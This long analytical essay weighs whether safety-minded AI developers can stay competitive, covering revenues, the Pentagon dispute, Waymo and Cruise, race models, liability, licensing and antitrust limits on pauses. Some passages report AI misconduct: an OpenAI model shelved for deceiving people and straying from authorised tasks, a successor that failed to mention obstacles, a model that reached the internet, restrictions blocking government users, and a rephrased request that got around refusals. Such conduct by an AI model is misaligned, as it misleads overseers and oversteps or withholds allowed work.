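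Both firms then followed OpenAI into the market. According to NDTV, Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023. Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public the same month. In February, Google's advertising had shown Bard making a mistake about a space telescope, and its parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Mollman (2023) describes employees pressing Pichai for a plan after a "demoralizing" demonstration. Investors reacted most visibly when Google rushed out a product that made the kind of error the company had worried about.

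The delay did not destroy Google's main business. Alphabet's revenue grew from $283 billion in 2022 to more than $400 billion in 2025. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's latest model, Gemini 4 Neon, third in the world, in a report called *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. Google was rich enough to catch up, much as Microsoft could afford to spend years improving Excel.

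The cost was probably larger for Anthropic, relative to its size. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes Amodei calling the decision "very commercially expensive", and Perrigo wrote that it had probably cost the company billions of dollars. That estimate is plausible. Consumers provide about half of OpenAI's revenue, or roughly $5 billion a quarter. If an earlier launch had won Anthropic business equal to a fifth of that, it would now be earning another $1 billion a quarter. But a start-up with 50 employees might not have had the computers to serve millions of people, so its lead could have been short.

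Anthropic survived the wait because investors kept funding it. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had invested $500 million, and by 2024 Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion in total from investors including Amazon and Google. RethinkDB, which also reached the market after its main rival, had far less money.

### What the two companies earn now

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives Anthropic's results from its prospectus. OpenAI has not published its accounts, so its figures come from news reports that cite people who have seen the figures.

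| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2025 | $1.4 billion | About $3.8 billion |
| Revenue, April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | About $6.7 billion |
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17 billion | About $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin, July to September 2026 | 15% | −109% |

OpenAI spent more than $2 for every $1 it took in, not counting certain costs such as paying staff in shares. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) cites a report that the company "remains far off from profitability".

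The revenue figures overstate Anthropic's lead. When a cloud company such as Amazon sells access to Claude, Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue. OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, as the Chinese news report *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (金融界, 2026) explains.

In October, OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Axios reported that the larger figure had counted partners' sales in full, as Anthropic does. If the ratio between those two figures held for the whole quarter, OpenAI's revenue on Anthropic's method would have been about $14 billion, and Anthropic's lead would shrink from 70 percent to about a fifth.

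Anthropic was also no longer growing faster than OpenAI. Its revenue grew by 47 percent in the third quarter, after 144 percent in the second, while OpenAI's grew by nearly 50 percent in the third.

OpenAI still benefits from its early start in the consumer market, where it has more than 100 million paying users. Anthropic earns most of its money from customers who pay by the amount of text and code its models process, and less from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Anthropic seems to have caught up mainly by selling to businesses, a market where ChatGPT's launch had not determined which company would lead.

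### OpenAI's pause and the model it shelved

OpenAI, which shipped first in 2022, also accepted some delays in 2026. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, it said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It then cut off live internet access while training its most advanced models and added a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

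During the pause, news broke that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had deceived people more often and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

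OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. On 17 November the research group Epoch AI reported that Astra roughly tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a month's delay should put a developer a little over one point behind. Fable 5.2 had beaten the previous record by five points.

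A month is therefore a short delay even in a fast-moving market, and OpenAI stayed level with the leader. Its sales may have suffered more. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) cites a report that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. If the report is right, the missing October model could be one reason for the stagnation, but so could price cuts and Anthropic's new model.

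Customers could not compare GPT-6.1 Astra with its replacement, just as they never saw the more secure version of Windows Vista, and they could not easily see what they had gained from the wait. OpenAI said GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as the older GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests. The newer model took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work.

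### What Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon cost

Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department is the best recent test of what happens when a developer refuses certain uses. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract, and President Trump said he had told every federal agency to stop using its products.

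Hours later, OpenAI announced its own deal with the department. According to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), the department had agreed to limits similar to Anthropic's. So the limits alone may not explain why the department dropped Anthropic and accepted OpenAI.

Many consumers took Anthropic's side. The next day Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that almost four times as many Americans uninstalled ChatGPT from their phones that Saturday as the day before. Switching chatbots takes a few minutes, so people could act on their opinion as easily as they had once left Internet Explorer.

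Fortune (2026) reported that Claude's free users had increased by more than 60 percent since the start of the year and that daily sign-ups had quadrupled. Some of that growth came before the dispute, and Anthropic had also run Super Bowl commercials in February that mocked OpenAI for putting advertisements in ChatGPT. Free users also bring in little money.

On 4 March the department formally labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that the label applied only when they used Claude as a direct part of a contract with the department, and that the vast majority were unaffected. Anthropic sued a few days later, and its executives told the court that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

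The company had an interest in reassuring customers in the first statement and in stressing the damage in the second. Both could still be true, because customers might avoid Claude even where the rule allowed it. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists examples from the court filings:

- Anthropic expected to lose more than $150 million a year from existing and planned defence contracts.
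- A partner switched to a rival model for a project at the Food and Drug Administration, which ended more than $100 million of expected business.
- Talks with financial institutions worth about $180 million were disrupted.
- One customer paused a $15 million contract and another cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million.

More than 100 business customers also contacted the company with worries about being associated with it.

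These examples add up to about $450 million. Even if Anthropic had lost all of it, the loss would equal about two and a half days of revenue at its third-quarter rate. In their larger estimate, the executives assumed that defence contractors and other cautious firms would leave too, and nobody outside the company can check how many did. Anthropic's revenue rose from about $4.8 billion in the first quarter to $17 billion in the third. Growth that fast could easily hide a loss of a few billion dollars over the year.

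By June, the defence department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to a department statement quoted in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026).

That month another part of the government acted against Anthropic for nearly the opposite reason, that it had refused too little. Amazon researchers had reportedly found that they could get its new model, Fable 5, to reveal weaknesses in software by rephrasing a question. The Commerce Department then barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and a related model, and Anthropic took both offline. The company called the weaknesses minor and said rival models could find them too.

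The courts have not settled the first dispute. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals court upheld the label two to one in September. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, partly because its built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic requested a rehearing in October. The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued that the court would probably grant the request.

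### Did safety win Anthropic its customers?

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told Perrigo that the company's essential bet was to show "that a safer technology makes more money". Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* argued that the bet was working and that the company's focus on safety was helping it win over big businesses. This is plausible, because a bank that lets a model handle customer records has a lot to lose if the model leaks them or ignores instructions. The bank might reasonably guess that a developer who worries about catastrophes is also careful about smaller failures.

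But this is a guess about reliability, which may be all that buyers are paying for. A bank could choose Claude because it makes fewer mistakes, without caring whether Anthropic delayed a release to protect the public.

Other people attribute Anthropic's success to its products. Landymore writes that the company "cornered the corporate customer market with its coding tools". A model that spends an hour writing and testing a program processes far more text and code than one that answers a question, so it brings in more money. Customers can also judge this work fairly easily by running the program. If coding was the main attraction, Anthropic succeeded where buyers could judge quality for themselves, as the lemons argument predicts.

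OpenAI's recovery fits this explanation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the growth to competitive new models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Anthropic says its own price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

Computing power also matters because a developer can sell only as much as its machines can process. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on computing bought at high prices under short contracts. It has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. A careful developer without that kind of backing could have had an equally good product but been unable to serve its customers.

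These explanations overlap, because a coding model that follows instructions and reports when a test has failed is both a better product and a safer one. To separate them, we would need a survey of buyers' stated reasons for choosing Claude over a similar rival, and none seems to exist.

### Is Anthropic still putting safety first?

If Anthropic is not a careful developer, its revenue is weak evidence of how markets treat careful developers. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* reported that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers ranged from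 safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably did not all have the same complaint.

The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. Its organisers also point to a promise the company dropped. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy to pause development of more powerful models if its safety measures were not ready, but in February 2026 it gave up its commitments to pause unilaterally.

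Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation in London, had warned in Perrigo's article that such voluntary commitments "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive".

Anthropic defended the change in February by arguing that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the world could end up less safe. It has long held that it needs to build powerful models to study their dangers. Amodei has also continued to call for restraint across the industry. PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) notes that the company filed for its share sale weeks after he published an essay in favour of slowing the most advanced models. On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI thought their strongest unreleased models were too unsafe to sell, and Anthropic said it might slow down or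 hold back.

Anthropic's February decision to drop its promise to pause is evidence about competition. The company argued partly from what rivals would do if it stopped, and it would have had less need for that argument if it had expected to keep its position during a pause. It dropped the promise before any customer could punish it for pausing, as DEC dropped its secure VAX system before anyone could buy it.

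Anthropic's record supports different conclusions about the three kinds of safety. Businesses have paid for reliability. Anthropic lost one large customer and gained many small ones by refusing some military uses, and its growth did not visibly slow. The clearest case of Anthropic delaying for everyone else's sake is still from 2022, and the company itself considers that delay expensive.

### Waymo and Cruise

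Driverless taxis are a clearer example of a careful AI developer beating a hastier one, because both needed permits to operate. Waymo, owned by Alphabet, and Cruise, owned mostly by General Motors, competed for the same passengers in San Francisco. Cruise moved faster and began charging for driverless rides there in June 2022. Waymo could not do so until August 2023, when California allowed both companies to charge for rides at any hour. By then, Cruise was already expanding to several other cities.

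On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. The department said Cruise had at first shown officials video of the collision but not of the car dragging her. Cruise later admitted in a criminal case that it had sent federal regulators a false report.

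General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it, and moved the technology into driver assistance for ordinary cars. Waymo kept its permits and grew. In February 2026 it raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion and said it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas.

Waymo and Cruise differed in more than care. Alphabet could afford to fund Waymo for longer, and General Motors said it stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis because of the time and money needed to expand and growing competition. Cruise's accident also began with another driver's mistake. Waymo has had faults too, and in December 2025 it recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

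Still, Cruise lost all its driverless business in California at once because it needed a permit, not because passengers stopped riding. The person Cruise injured was not a customer, and in an ordinary software market her injury might have cost the company very little. American AI developers do not normally need a permit to release a chatbot, although the order that took Fable 5 offline shows that the government can sometimes stop one.

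## What would let a safety-focused AI developer stay competitive?

A careful AI developer can already compete on safety that customers notice, such as whether a model follows instructions and does not delete their files. Care that mainly protects people other than its customers is harder to sustain, because rivals who skip it gain time and lose few customers. To sustain it, a developer probably needs rules that also bind its rivals, or laws that make them pay for the harm they cause.

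### How AI differs from ordinary software

A developer that runs its own model can replace it for every customer at once, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it withdrew an overly flattering ChatGPT update within days. This makes it tempting to ship early. But engineers cannot fix a neural network by correcting one faulty line, so they usually retrain it or add filters, and either can cause problems elsewhere. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, the developer cannot recall other people's copies. A patch also comes too late if the model has already helped someone make a weapon.

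Much of the harm from a bad AI system falls on people who did not choose it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of software that helps courts assess people awaiting trial. If the software is biased, the accused suffer more than the court that bought it.

Buyers can see whether a model writes working code, but not whether it would deceive them once in a million tasks. The developer may not know either. The lemons problem therefore applies to rare, dangerous behaviour in AI much as it does to security flaws in other software.

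Customers, including businesses, can switch between AI models fairly easily for now. A company whose software uses one model can usually move to another after some testing. A developer that releases a model a month late can therefore win customers back, which BlackBerry could not do with its phones. Those customers will leave just as easily if its models fall behind. Switching may become harder as people connect AI agents to their accounts and the agents build up a memory of their users' work.

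Some safety work also improves the product. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained on human feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The training made the model better at following instructions, which customers want and which is a basic part of safety.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which safety slows developers down. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

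Suppose one developer has a capability of 0.8 and its only rival has 0.6. If the rival does nothing for safety, it scores 0.6, so the leader can still win with a safety level of just under 0.2, but the chance of disaster is about 80 percent. Against a rival with a capability of 0.1 and no safety, the leader could raise its safety level to almost 0.7 and still win, and the chance of disaster would be about 30 percent.

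How far a rival cuts safety depends on how much it minds losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity (*e*). A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it and 1 − *e* to every other team, while a disaster is worth nothing to anyone. If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

The leader in the example chooses a safety level of 0.2 when enmity is 1, but can choose 0.4 when enmity is 0.5. At the lower enmity, the rival could still win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, but it would then have only a 20 percent chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 40 percent chance of a success worth 0.5 to it, which is just as good.

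We can use the paper's formulas to calculate the average chance of disaster for different races. For the table, we assume that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
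| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The race becomes more dangerous with more teams and with more enmity between them. Surprisingly, it is safest when teams know neither their rivals' capabilities nor their own. A team that knows it is weak takes bigger risks to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

Adding teams can also reduce the danger if capability matters much more than the speed gained by skimping on safety, and each team knows only its own capability. A weak, reckless team is then less likely to win.

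### Does safety always slow a developer down?

In this model, each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. If it reduced speed by only half a unit, the leader in the example could sustain a safety level of almost 0.4 against the rival that puts nothing into safety. Training on human feedback may not reduce a developer's sales, since it makes an AI model more useful. The one-for-one assumption fits better when a developer tests a finished AI model for months, or refuses to release one that deceives its testers.

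*To regulate or not* (2019), another model of an AI race, also assumes that safe development costs more and takes longer. Both models therefore describe care for outsiders better than they describe work on reliability.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume a single winner, but real developers release new models every few months and can fall behind with one release, then lead with a later one. Askell and colleagues note that even a race without a finish line gives companies a reason to hurry, especially when the gap between them is small. They acknowledge, however, that late entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, so being first may be worth less than the race models assume.

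Some experimental evidence suggests that falling behind makes people less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing with an opponent. Those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A laboratory game is only weak evidence about companies, which have engineers, lawyers and reputations to consider.

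*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is in anyone's interest, even if rivals race. It argues that people may overestimate the value of winning, and that racing makes rivals more likely to race too. Developers who came to believe this would have less reason to cut back on safety, even without a change in the law.

### What one developer can achieve alone

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compared restraint by one lab with a rule that binds every lab. In the paper, three labs compete to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each divides its computing power among serving customers, researching safety and making its models more capable.

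Gan sets the numbers so that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability, finish in 18 months and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They are assumptions, so the comparisons are more useful than the absolute figures.

| Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe if one lab limits itself to this | If all three do |
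|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 57% | 6% |

A lab that almost stops its capability research gets only about a quarter of the benefit that a common rule would bring, and gives up most of its chance of leading the market. Its rivals slow down somewhat in response, but still use 35 percent of their computing power for capability research.

In this model, labs race because they want to lead the market and because each ignores the danger its speed creates for the others. If each lab took full account of that danger but still competed for the market, the gap in risk between racing and a common rule would shrink by 61 percent. When Gan assumes a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, the gap shrinks by 80 percent. Making developers bear more of the harm could therefore close much of the gap, even if they still compete fiercely.

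Gan leaves out the money labs earn from customers while they race, so the model cannot show whether buyers would reward the slower lab.

### When markets, courts and regulators reward care

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, drew on the economics of product safety. A company has good commercial reasons to make a product safe if both it and its customers know how dangerous the product is, customers prefer safer products, and the company expects to deal with them for a long time. When customers cannot judge the danger, or the harm falls on other people, liability law and regulation can supply some of the missing incentive. Askell and colleagues thought the incentives from the market, liability law and regulation were all weaker for AI than for most products.

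They also asked why drug companies, which gain a lot by reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible explanation was that regulators, courts and customers already make an unsafe drug expensive for its maker. AI developers would need similar pressure in time to prevent harm. If one new system put its maker many years ahead, customers and courts might not be able to respond before the system did serious harm. In that case, checks before release would be more useful than penalties afterwards.

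Developers may all prefer a safer race but not trust one another to slow down. Askell and colleagues argue that cooperation is more likely if developers trust each other, if all gain a lot when everyone takes care, and if all suffer a lot when nobody does. They add that cooperation is also more likely if a careful developer loses little when others cheat, and if cheating brings only a small advantage.

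### Independent testing

Public tests by outsiders could help customers recognise safer models, if a careless developer could not easily pass them. The largest recent commitment to testing, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, does not require developers to publish the results. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. According to Gan, it calls for each company to have internal safety controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results.

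The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." If developers choose and pay their own auditors, they will have the same reason to prefer lenient ones that software vendors had under the Common Criteria.

Even strict audits might not slow the race. Gan calculated that if every lab raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 54 percent, because the labs would also raise the share used for capability from 50 to 75 percent. No real company could sustain that split for long, since it leaves no computing power for customers. The result therefore probably understates what audits could achieve, but a developer that passes an audit would still gain by moving faster.

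### Liability and insurance

Liability changes who pays for harm, and should work best for harms that are fairly common and that a developer can afford to cover. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. The European Union's new product liability rules also cover AI systems, but in 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove an AI developer was at fault.

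A developer cannot lose more than it owns, even if it causes a catastrophe. Suppose a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, which is an expected loss of $1 billion. If the developer's assets are worth $500 billion, its own expected loss is at most $50 million. It would not pay $100 million for a precaution that removed the danger, even though the precaution would be worth $1 billion to society.

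Compulsory insurance could make a developer pay for some of this risk in advance, but insurers can also pay only so much. The American nuclear industry partly solves this problem by making the owners of other reactors contribute when an accident at one reactor costs more than its insurance covers. This gives each owner a reason to care how safely the others operate. A similar fund for AI would make developers share more of each other's losses, which Askell and colleagues thought would encourage cooperation, but it still could not cover the largest disasters.

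### Legal duties and licences

As in aviation, a careful developer loses much less if its rivals must do the same safety work. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

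California's 2025 law on frontier AI mostly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The law doesn't normally require a developer to get approval before it releases a model.

Amodei welcomed the first American measures in June 2026 but thought they were at least a year behind the technology. At the same time, Anthropic published a legislative proposal on testing frontier models and said it would put substantial money behind it. A developer that already tests thoroughly would find such a law easier to follow than its rivals would, so Anthropic has a commercial interest in the proposal as well as a safety argument for it.

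The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to any agency of this kind, calling it "a DMV for AI" (Fortune, 2026), a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. He predicted long queues of models waiting for approval, and said the rules would handicap the United States because China would not adopt them.

The history of the Orange Book supports his worry about queues, since some secure products were out of date by the time the government graded them. A two-week test would do much less damage, especially if every rival had to wait as long. His point about China is harder to answer. An American licence could cover Chinese models sold in the United States, but not those sold elsewhere. A sales licence would also not cover dangerous models that companies use only internally.

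### Agreements to slow down

Developers could also agree among themselves to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that his company did not need to wait for an exemption to begin.

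Six days later, four people who paid for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) notes that they did not object to a company slowing down on its own. But of the options in Gan's model, slowing down alone achieves the least and hurts the careful company the most.

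AI labs that agree with each other to pause take a legal risk. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that American courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms. But they condemn some agreements, including those to limit output, without considering any justification, and a pause could look like one of these. In an earlier case, engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by saying that such bidding would endanger public safety, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence.

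According to Felstead, a company that decides for itself when to pause faces little legal risk. A formal agreement between companies is the riskiest option, while separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend. But a pause needs firm commitments, checks and penalties for cheating to hold, and those would prove in court that the companies had made an agreement.

The request for an exemption drew hostile responses. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for broad protection. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* says that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.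 Their suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement to slow down could also protect the leading companies' positions and save them money.

In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) supported a narrower measure, a bill to protect joint work on security risks. Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allowed more of this work than the debate suggested.

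In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts whether the law should treat an agreement to slow the release of new AI capabilities as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection. The panel considered whether existing law was enough or regulators needed to issue clearer guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission were already revising their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026).

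Guidance could make it safer for companies to share test results or warn one another about dangerous behaviour. It would give less protection to a binding pause, because customers and state governments could still sue. Sharing information without agreeing on speed might make development less safe. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that learns how close its rival is may cut safety to stay ahead. Gan found that labs would slow down if they all published every capability finding immediately, since none could then get ahead, but foreign rivals would get the findings too.

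Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop when a model crosses a specified danger threshold. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear, and a careful developer would not have to trust its American rivals to stop voluntarily. He saw no sign that Congress would pass such a law soon. The law would also fall short of the pause Anthropic says it would join, in which developers in several countries would stop and each could check that the others had.
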